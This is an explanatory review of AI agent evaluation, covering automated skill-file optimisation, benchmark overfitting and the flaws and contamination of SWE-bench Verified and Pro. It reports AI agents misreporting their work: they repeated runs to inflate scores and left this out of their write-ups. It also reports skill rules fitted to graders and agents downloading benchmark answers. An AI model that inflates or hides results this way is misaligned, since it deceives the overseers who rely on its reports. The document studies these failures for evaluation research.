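AI agents that do research also describe their results, and those descriptions can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to beat a strong existing method. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

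On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the agent could see. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than they had earned. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up. The ByteDance agents, by contrast, had repeated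 their tests to measure how much of a score was luck.

The write-ups also described at length the new methods, which did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Most statements were accurate, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from the text alone. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check everything such an agent produces, which removes some of the benefit of using one. They are unsure whether the agents meant to deceive or were confused.

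These failures do not contradict the success at ByteDance, where the agents could reach their target by combining methods they already knew, whereas Epoch AI's task required a new idea. However, the test covers only one human invention, and most human attempts to match a published advance would probably fail as well.

Access to the idea wasn't enough either. The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique without citing its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, it did not match the original result.

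## Agent instructions rewritten until the practice tasks pass

A developer can also raise an agent's score by rewriting its skill file, the instructions it loads before each task. These may include procedures, checklists, warnings and sometimes code. The method works even on models whose weights the developer can't access. Anyone can also read the file to see what the practice added, which is nearly impossible with a fine-tuned model because the changes are spread over billions of numbers.

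People wrote the first skill files by hand, but by 2026 several research groups had automated the work. In their systems, an agent attempts practice tasks, a language model reads the transcripts and edits the file, and the new version replaces the old one if it passes a check.

### One round of SkillOpt

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tightly controlled version of this loop. It splits a benchmark's tasks into a practice set, a selection set for deciding whether to keep an edit, and a test set for the final score. The loop uses two models, the agent and an editor.

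At the default settings, the agent attempts 40 practice tasks with the current file. The editor separates the failed transcripts from the successful ones and reads them in groups of eight, because a mistake that recurs across several tasks is a better reason for a new rule than a single failure. It proposes passages to add, delete or replace, merges duplicates, and keeps the most promising edits, up to a limit of four that falls to two as training goes on.

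The agent then attempts the selection tasks with the edited file. SkillOpt keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the current one. When it rejects a version, it records the edits and the drop in score, and gives the editor this record in later rounds.

After each full pass through the practice tasks, the agent attempts 20 of them twice, once with the file from the previous pass and once with the current file. The editor looks at which tasks improved and which got worse, then writes longer-term advice into a part of the file that ordinary edits can't change. Removing both this step and the editor's running notes lowered GPT-5.5's score on SpreadsheetBench, a spreadsheet-editing benchmark, from 77.5% to 55.0%.

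Very few edits pass the check. In six runs with GPT-5.5 as both agent and editor, each final file included between one and four updates, and the longest file had only 1,995 tokens. With these files, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%, and its score on SpreadsheetBench rose from 41.8% to 80.7%. The test tasks played no part in the editing, so SkillOpt clearly did more than store answers.

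Some of the rules are about the test, though. One rule in the spreadsheet file is to write finished values into the cells when the grader reads cell values, even if the request mentions a formula such as XLOOKUP. A real user who asks for a formula probably wants one that updates when the data change. Another rule, for a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, is to choose the strongest theorem the agent can justify over weaker statements that are also true. This helps with questions that ask for the strongest statement but is of little use in other mathematics. Both rules will also raise scores on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks.

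### How much of the gain remains on new tasks

Yang and colleagues mainly report test scores, which leaves open how much of the improvement on the practice tasks is lost on the test. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measured this loss for six existing methods. Five, including SkillOpt, revise a file repeatedly, while in the sixth the model writes a file once and never changes it.

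Every method used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, as both agent and editor, and had at most 20 rounds. The six benchmarks cover spreadsheets, software repair (SWE-bench Verified), health questions, scientific visualisation, and two sets of programming tasks in the statistical language R. The R tasks come from RBioBench, which the same team built. Most benchmarks had 40 practice tasks, 20 tasks for checking edits, and 17 to 40 test tasks. The test tasks were not used until each method had chosen its final file.

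The researchers compare each file with having no file at all:

training gain = practice score with the file − practice score without it

test gain = test score with the file − test score without it

retention = test gain − training gain.

On SpreadsheetBench, for example, SkillOpt's file raised the practice score from 42.5% to 67.5%, a gain of 25 points, and the test score from 27.5% to 40.0%, a gain of 12.5 points. Retention was therefore 12.5 − 25 = −12.5 points, and half of the practice gain carried over to the test. Both gains have to be measured from the scores without a file because the test tasks were harder. Comparing 67.5% directly with 40.0% would attribute the whole 27.5-point drop to the file, although 15 points of it also appeared without the file.

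The six methods produced 36 final results, one for each method on each benchmark, and 21 of them showed a gain on the training tasks. Of these 21, five kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 results, including two of those three, had a lower test score than the agent had without a file.

Three benchmarks account for 18 of the 21 training gains, and they differ a lot. These are averages over the six methods, in percentage points:

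| Benchmark | Training gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | 7.2 | 6.7 |

On HealthBench, nearly all of the gain carried over to the test questions, even though they came from medical specialties that the practice questions didn't cover. The reason is unclear, and six benchmarks are too few to identify it.

The count of five, 13 and three is approximate, because one task changes the score by 2.5 points on a 40-task test. The best retention of any file, +3.4 points, came from one extra practice task and one extra test task. The other four files that kept their whole gain had retention of 0.4 points or less.

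The file that the model wrote once was never revised in response to failures, yet its retention was −5 points on both SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench. Some of the loss in the other files may therefore be chance, or the test tasks may have left less room for any file to help. On SpreadsheetBench, the five revised files kept about 31% of their training gain on average, compared with 50% for the unrevised one. Revision may have made the loss worse, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

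The check on each edit was also weak because it used only 20 tasks. The agent solved seven of them with SkillOpt's final spreadsheet file, compared with six without a file. On RBioBench, SkillOpt's final file lowered the practice score from 42.5% to 15.0%. SkillOpt compares each version with the previous file, which may explain how it ended up with a file that was worse than none.

SkillOpt's 12.5-point test gain in this experiment is much smaller than the 39 points that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and different selections of tasks. SkillOpt was still the best of the six existing methods on SpreadsheetBench.

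### "When required" becomes "always"

One edit from the RBioBench run shows how a skill file can overfit. Each task requires an R program that produces certain output files. The skill file included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. In round nine, SkillOpt's editor rewrote the instruction so that the agent would create one for every task. The practice score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

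The editor had seen a limited set of failures and wrote a rule for every future task. An edit in round two of the same run also applied to every task, but it raised the practice score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. It added instructions to verify that all the required files existed and to check the number of rows and columns. Unlike an extra file, which is useful only on some tasks, these checks are useful on almost any task.

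A 5-point change is only two tasks out of 40, so this example shows how this can happen but not how common it is. In other files, Piao and colleagues found similar rules that transferred poorly to other tasks. One rule named specific columns and a specific output file as if every task had them.

They also tested whether a language model could spot such problems by reading the files. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each finished file on five questions. The question with the most weight was whether the file described a reusable procedure or hard-coded the details of specific tasks. They then compared every pair of files from the same benchmark. The file with the higher rating also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs, or 86%. Of the other 18 pairs, ten had equal test scores.

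This figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy. The comparison on each benchmark includes the researchers' own method, described below, which had the best test score every time. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge also gave that method the highest rating, which accounts for six of its 13 correct pairs. The judge was right on only seven of the other 15 pairs, about what guessing would achieve.

The judge was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual changes in test score was 0.39 for 21 spreadsheet edits and about zero for 24 RBioBench edits. It predicted that both the summary-file edit and the useful checking edit would do harm. Developers therefore still need to run an edit on tasks to find out whether it helps.

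### Three ways to reduce the problem

Piao and colleagues' remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), is to write a new skill file for each task instead of reusing one file for all of them. The model reads the task and a general guide to writing skill files, writes the file, and discards it after one use. A column name can then appear in one task's file without affecting the next task. To correct a fault found in practice, GSO changes only one of the guide's six parts, and it keeps the change only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks.

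GSO scored highest on all six benchmarks. It beat SkillOpt by 60.0% to 40.0% on SpreadsheetBench and by 47.5% to 25.0% on SWE-bench. But during the test, GSO also made an extra model call to write each file, checked its own output and could retry once. The other methods did none of this. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiment which part of GSO caused the improvement.

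On SpreadsheetBench, GSO gained 12.5 points on the practice tasks and 32.5 on the test tasks. Practice rarely helps more on unseen tasks than on the practiced ones, which suggests that learning from practice was not the main cause of the gains. Running the unedited starting guide with the same check and retry would show how much the learning contributed.

*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps one shared file but generates more edits and checks them differently. For each set of failures, its editor writes four alternative edits. The method first tries all four on the tasks that failed, then runs the best two on the full set of tasks. It accepts an edit only if the edit fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks fewer than a set limit. In one case, an edit that expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150 fixed 20 tasks but broke 23, so SkillBoost rejected it.

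Lin and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks. With SkillOpt's files, the models scored an average of 7.8 points lower on the test tasks than on the practice tasks, compared with 0.1 points lower with SkillBoost's. Unlike retention, this raw gap doesn't correct for harder test tasks, but it is still useful for comparing the two methods. SkillBoost also had the higher test score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. As with GSO, the evidence comes from the people who designed the method.

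The third approach doesn't use the benchmark's grader during practice. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that starts with only a task. It searches documentation, code and other public sources, writes a skill file and builds its own practice tests from facts it can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The real tests stay hidden until the end, so the system can't fit the skill file to their faults.

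On SkillsBench, which has tasks from 11 fields, OpenSkill raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2 from 25.0% to 42.1%. With files written by people, the models scored 44.5% and 44.8%. When the models wrote files from memory in one attempt, Opus fell to 23.9% and GPT-5.2 rose only to 32.2%. The gains were much smaller on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, where Opus went from 81.6% to 82.7%. Looking things up may help less there, and Opus already did well without a file. OpenSkill writes each file for a particular task, so its results show little about whether a file written for one task would help with others.

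### Does a skill file help weak models more?

Yang and colleagues gave seven models the same kind of practice, with a separate file for each. Small models often gained a lot. The average score of GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, rose from 30.7% to 57.4%. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 64.3% with a file, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 59.7% without one.

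This again compares a model that has practised with one that hasn't. With its own file, GPT-5.4 scored 72.4%. Its lead over GPT-5.4 mini was 10.8 points when neither model had a file and 8.1 points when both did, so practice removed only a quarter of it. Practice can also reveal a difference between models, as GPT-5.5 was about a point behind GPT-5.4 without files but almost 10 points ahead with them.

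A weak model can improve its score by editing its own instructions. GPT-5.4 nano's spreadsheet score rose by 11.9 points with its own edits, compared with 19.0 points with edits by GPT-5.5. Across two small models and two benchmarks, self-editing produced 56% to 74% of the gain from the stronger model's edits. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying edits and keeping the ones that worked.

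A file prepared for one model can help another much less than that model's own file would. The spreadsheet file made for GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 9.4 points, close to the 11.4 points from mini's own file. The same file raised nano's score by only 3.0 points, compared with 19.0 from nano's own. Nano's result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the files as reusable procedures that are not overfit to a single model.

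Lin and colleagues gave files optimised for Claude Opus 4.6 to two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The table shows each model's gain in points over having no file. It omits function calling because the paper gives inconsistent scores for Kimi there.

| Benchmark | Opus, own file | DeepSeek, Opus's file | DeepSeek, own file | Kimi, Opus's file | Kimi, own file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
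| SpreadsheetBench | 32.5 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 47.4 | 3.2 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| ALFWorld | 12.3 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Neither DeepSeek nor Kimi lost points, but the mathematics file that raised Opus's score by 47 points raised theirs by less than 5. They did better with files based on their own failures. Opus may also have been better at following the advice, since its own files helped it more than DeepSeek's and Kimi's files helped them.

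A model needs some ability to follow an instruction file. When Lin and colleagues used Qwen3.7-plus to prepare files for three smaller Qwen models, scores on a set of simulated household tasks rose by 8.6 points for the smallest model, 14.4 for the middle one and 16.3 for the largest. On ALFWorld, SkillBoost raised the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, from 14.7% to 25.8%, and that of the 120-billion-parameter version from 29.1% to 70.2%. The SkillBoost paper does not make clear whether both versions used the same file, so the ALFWorld result is weaker evidence about how well each model follows the same instructions.

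These results and Yang and colleagues' results don't support a simple rule about model size. A weak model may have more to learn from a file but be worse at using it, while a strong model may have already learned what the file contains.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, found no consistent relationship with size either. They had five models write skill files from the transcripts of six models, without testing and revising the files afterwards. Across five benchmarks, 75% of the combinations improved a model's score and 25% lowered it. On ALFWorld, 47% lowered it.

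They also found that a good agent isn't necessarily a good writer of skill files. GPT-5.4 had the best unaided score on SpreadsheetBench, but the files it wrote added an average of only 1.7 points there, the smallest gain from any of the five writers. Files by the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added an average of 5.9. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from its own file and 14.7 from Flash-Lite's.

### A strong model writes for weaker ones

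Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried to pass on a specialised skill with a tool called upskill (*We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!*, 2026). With some human guidance, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a CUDA kernel, a small program that runs on an Nvidia chip. A model then turned the record of that session into a skill file, which the team gave to several models.

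Kimi K2 Thinking became more accurate and used fewer tokens, while Opus 4.5 used more tokens with no clear gain in accuracy. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a later talk about upskill, Claude Haiku also improved with fewer tokens, but GPT-OSS became slightly less accurate. The blog post says that a skill that works on weaker models will definitely work on stronger ones, but its Opus result contradicts this.

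In a sample run in the post, a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rose from 40% to 85%. But the test cases behind such figures can be very easy. In one, the task is to write a configuration file for Nvidia's H100 chip, and any answer that contains "9.0" passes. The skill file lists "compute capability 9.0" for the H100 and includes a sample configuration with that number. Another case checks the answer for the name of a standard CUDA file, and neither case tests whether a kernel runs.

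For questions like the first, the file contained the answer. That can be useful to a programmer who needs the H100's number, but the result can't show that the weaker models learned how to write kernels. A fairer test would have them write a different kernel, then compile it and measure its speed.

### A procedure without the answer

*EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to distinguish learning a procedure from copying a solution. An agent's earlier work and its test share engineering problems but not code, business rules or interfaces. The researchers call this "capability overlap without solution overlap".

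In one practice project, for example, a billing program left corrections out of its reports until the agent repaired the query. A test project about creators' rights uses a different system, but it also has to show later corrections when someone reads the records. The billing code would not work there, but what the agent learned from repairing it might help.

The benchmark has 30 practice projects and 13 test projects, and each can take hours. To test a booking system, the grader sends 64 identical requests at once and requires exactly one booking. It also kills a running process and checks that a replacement finishes the work without doing anything twice.

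Tan and colleagues condensed the records of the practice projects into 20 skills and gave them to GPT-5.5. They ran four of the test projects three times each, with and without the skills. With the skills, the share of test cases passed rose only from 46.6% to 51.3%, but the average coding time fell from 189 minutes to 84. The agent made fewer, larger edits and spent less effort on trial and error.

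The small rise in the pass rate is uncertain. One project gained 15 points, another lost 1.5, and the rest gained 4 points or less. A set of 20 skills made from 30% of the original text had a pass rate of 52.6%, slightly higher than the full set's, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

The time saving is more convincing, because that second set of 20 skills also cut the average to 92 minutes. When the researchers removed the main engineering procedures and kept only three basic skills, the average rose again to at least 191 minutes. Removing the procedures also shortened the instructions, so the result doesn't prove which content mattered. But the agent had no old solution to copy in any of these runs, so the time saving is good evidence that a skill file can pass on a procedure. The test covered only one model and four projects, so it is too early to say how often that happens.

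## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark that became a target

For about 18 months, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, as a headline measure of coding ability. OpenAI, which had helped create it in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Many of the tests were faulty, which mostly made models look worse than they were. Models from several companies had also seen some of the answers during training, and remembering them raised their scores.

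### How an old bug becomes a task

The parent benchmark, SWE-bench, came out in 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an "issue", a fault report posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer later fixed the fault and added tests to check the repair. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was just before the fix, and has to repair the fault without seeing the tests.

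The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent fixed the bug. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, whether or not the project's maintainers would have accepted its code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a fair task. In SymPy, a program for algebra, the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue contains this text and the error message. The test checks that kernS returns the right expression for the same text, so any sensible repair should pass.

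Another task was nearly impossible. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The test required the program to display a warning with exact wording, which the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove unfair tasks. Three people rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI rejected a task if any one of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had removed some unfair ones.

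By early 2026, the record was 80.9%. The benchmark had become a standard part of model announcements, and OpenAI used it to track whether its models were becoming dangerously capable of working on their own. Other researchers built training tasks in the same format. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected over 21,000 of them in *SWE-rebench*. They also pointed out that teams often developed their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit a harness to the benchmark even if the model has never trained on it.

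### The problems that o3 kept failing

Progress slowed in the six months before OpenAI withdrew its support, when the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 30 more tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 problems that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

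About 49 of these had tests so narrow that they required one particular way of writing the repair. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests try to load a function called get_annotation. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately.

About 26 problems had tests that were too wide, because they checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, one SymPy repair had fixed three separate bugs in a function. The benchmark's tests cover all three, but its task describes only one. The remaining seven or so problems had various other flaws.

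The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct repairs make models fail, so faulty tasks were bound to be overrepresented in the audit. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the faulty share of the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. OpenAI did not audit those problems, so the true share is probably higher.

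Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks. They gave two language models the issue and tests for each task and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct repair that failed the tests. They counted a task as too strict if both models answered yes. By this measure, 23% of the tasks were too strict. The share was 85% among tasks that none of the 30 best published agents had solved and 5% among tasks that at least 90% of them had solved.

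On tasks that people had already labelled, the two judges had caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. But most of these tasks were unusually clear cases, on which all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had agreed. The judges agreed with each other less often on the full benchmark, so 23% is a rougher estimate than you would expect from those error rates.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed repairs, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may still have been wrong, because loosening any test lets more repairs pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs passed. Counting all the newly accepted repairs would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 agents' results, or roughly 7 to 12 points. This is probably an upper estimate,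 but even half of it would about equal the last six months of progress.

### Which models had seen the answers?

In the second part of its audit, OpenAI tested for contamination. For each task, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the original fix and 15 turns to find a prompt that would make each model output what it had memorized about the task. Another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer.

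All three models had memorized details of at least some tasks. Given only the identifier of a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, Gemini reproduced the original change to the rule for valid usernames, including the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given part of an issue about missing usernames. It wrote the same new condition as the original programmer, which also covered missing passwords, even though the part it was given didn't mention them.

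The Claude example is a little weaker because Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the original fix had deleted. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, so Claude might have remembered the old program rather than the solution. It would still have had an advantage over someone seeing the code for the first time.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence does not fully support this, because it published examples of contaminated tasks but no count of them, and it did not measure how many points each model gained from memorization. The conclusion is most plausible for the last few points, where the faulty tasks are concentrated.

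### Two errors that partly cancel

Memory is especially useful when a task has a faulty test, because it can supply a detail missing from the issue. The tests for another Django task require a new setting called edit_only, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

The two errors can partly offset each other. Suppose a model can properly solve 80% of sound tasks, and 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge. It will solve 80% of the other 418, or about 334, and score 66.9%. If it also remembers enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, its score rises to 73.1%, which is closer to 80% only because of what it remembers. An equally skilled model that remembers none of the faulty tasks would score 6 points lower.

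OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. It may not have solved all of them from memory, since an agent can sometimes guess a name or a message by following a project's conventions. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks with overly strict tests that nearly all the leading agents passed.

Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the repairs from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. Because weak tests raise scores, we can't correct the published scores just by adding points for overly strict tests. Nobody has corrected for strict tests, weak tests and memorization together, so it is unclear whether the top scores were too high or too low overall.

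### The same problem in different words

Word-matching searches of the training data mainly catch copies of benchmark items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies training examples that such searches miss, which are equivalent to a test item but worded differently. It calls training on these examples soft contamination. An example counts as equivalent if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

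One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain a function that does the same thing. It shares almost no text with MBPP's solution and uses a different method, but a model that has learned it can solve the exercise.

The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its training data are public. They searched a 1% sample of the text from its main training and all the data from its later training. One model found similar passages, and another judged whether they were equivalent. Every MBPP item had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The standard filters they tried removed at most 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. Pi et al. and Ivison et al. relied on word-matching searches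 to check their terminal training data, so their agents could have benefited from soft contamination too.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the items in one half and tested it on both halves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or the range where they tried several kinds of rewording.

| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: practised half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: practised half | Reworded: other half |
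|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 86–88 | 86–88 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28–39 | 28–37 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on items that had no duplicate in the training data. It can't have remembered those answers, so it had learned how to handle that type of question. Holding out half of the benchmark would therefore not have exposed the inflation. Training on the most similar passages that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, so text on related subjects was not enough to produce the gain.

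However, the effect varies a lot. Reworded logic puzzles were useless or harmful, perhaps because the rewording made the examples too different from the test. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied items, while reworded ones helped both halves about equally.

The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 of Olmo's training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP item, and mixed rewritten MuSR items into ordinary training data at that rate. Across three models, accuracy on the half of MuSR that the models had not practised on was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because accuracy fell during training on clean data. MuSR had no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, so the experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as widely duplicated as MBPP, not that published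 MuSR scores are inflated by 10 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. But the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored close to chance on it, so a flat score there is weak evidence that the gains were shallow. Training on the reworded MBPP items also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like transfer. Knowing how to flatten a list is useful, and with exercises this common, it is hard to separate contamination from ordinary learning. Claude Opus 4.5 had also written worked answers for the training examples, so some of the improvement may have come from copying a stronger model's reasoning.

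None of these experiments used SWE-bench or agents, but they show that a model's score can be inflated even after its developer has filtered every copy of the benchmark out of the training data.

### How much harder are the new tasks?

Another check is to test models on new tasks, because a model can't have trained on a repair written after its training ended. Badertdinov and colleagues automatically collected recent GitHub issues. They ran the same models in the same simple harness on SWE-bench Verified and on issues from March and April 2025, and averaged five runs.

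| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

Every model did worse on the new tasks, but not all of the drop should be attributed to memorization. The researchers warn that their automatic process lets through some tasks that are badly described or impossible. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI's developers screened the original SWE-bench for such tasks. A lack of careful screening could therefore cause a drop as large as DeepSeek's without any contamination.

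The differences between models are more informative. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 was 4.5 points ahead of the December version on SWE-bench Verified but slightly behind it on the new tasks. Harder tasks should have lowered both versions' scores without removing the newer one's lead. The March version may have benefited on SWE-bench Verified from contamination or from more practice with similar problems. But the new set is small, so a handful of tasks could account for much of the change.

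SWE-bench Pro changes even more things at once. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. To make contamination less likely, they took the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, and bought private code from startups. When the benchmark appeared, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

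Much of this drop has causes other than memorization. The original fixes in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across about four files, whereas 161 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines. The spending limit also affected scores. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with a limit of $2 per attempt, compared with 41.8% in the main results. GPT-5 also relied on a list of requirements that people had written for each task. With the $2 limit but without the list, it solved only 8.4%, largely because the tests expected details that it could no longer know.

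GPT-5's score seems to drop sharply again on the private tasks, to 15.7%. But Deng and colleagues do not make clear whether the $2 limit applied to this result. All six models in the private table also appear in the public table with the limit, while only two appear in the main public table, so the fair comparison may be with GPT-5's 25.9% on the public tasks under the limit. Even this gap could reflect the difficulty of a startup's code, which may have unusual conventions and fewer explanatory notes.

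Deng and colleagues kept back 858 tasks, designed to mirror the public ones but taken from different open-source projects, so that they could later check for overfitting. Nobody seems to have reported how models' scores on the two sets compare. That would be a better test, because a large gap would be much harder to explain by a difference in difficulty. An even better test would compare a model's scores on tasks from the same projects, screened in the same way, from before and after its training data ends.

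When OpenAI ran the same memory test on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Memory therefore probably inflated scores less on SWE-bench Pro, but the test doesn't show how many points of the original drop were due to memory.

Changes to the test setup can move scores by as much as these drops. On SWE-rebench, the continuing leaderboard run by Badertdinov's team, the model Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on tasks from January 2026 and 58.5% on those from February. In between, the team had removed an 80-step limit, dropped the worked demonstrations from the prompt, and started to supply the names of functions that some tests needed. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February with 65.3%, whereas the best result in the original study, in spring 2025, was 31.1%, by GPT-4.1. The setup changes make it impossible to measure the improvement exactly,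 but models had clearly become much better at new tasks too, so memorization alone does not explain the rise on SWE-bench Verified.

### The replacement had faults too

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. A day later, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested change. In one task, the original programmer had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the tests included the same mistake, so an agent that wrote the check correctly would fail.

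By the summer, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and the company stopped recommending the benchmark. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an earlier filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks for strict tests alone, but the researchers had no sound SWE-bench Pro tasks to measure false alarms on.

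Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which made the original, and Da was a lead author of the first version. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the faults that AI reviewers had flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the old instructions nor the solution had to solve the task from the new ones. The team also cut agents off from the internet, because some had been downloading the answers. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

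| Main fault | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | Lower | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lower | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | Lower | 228 | 19 |
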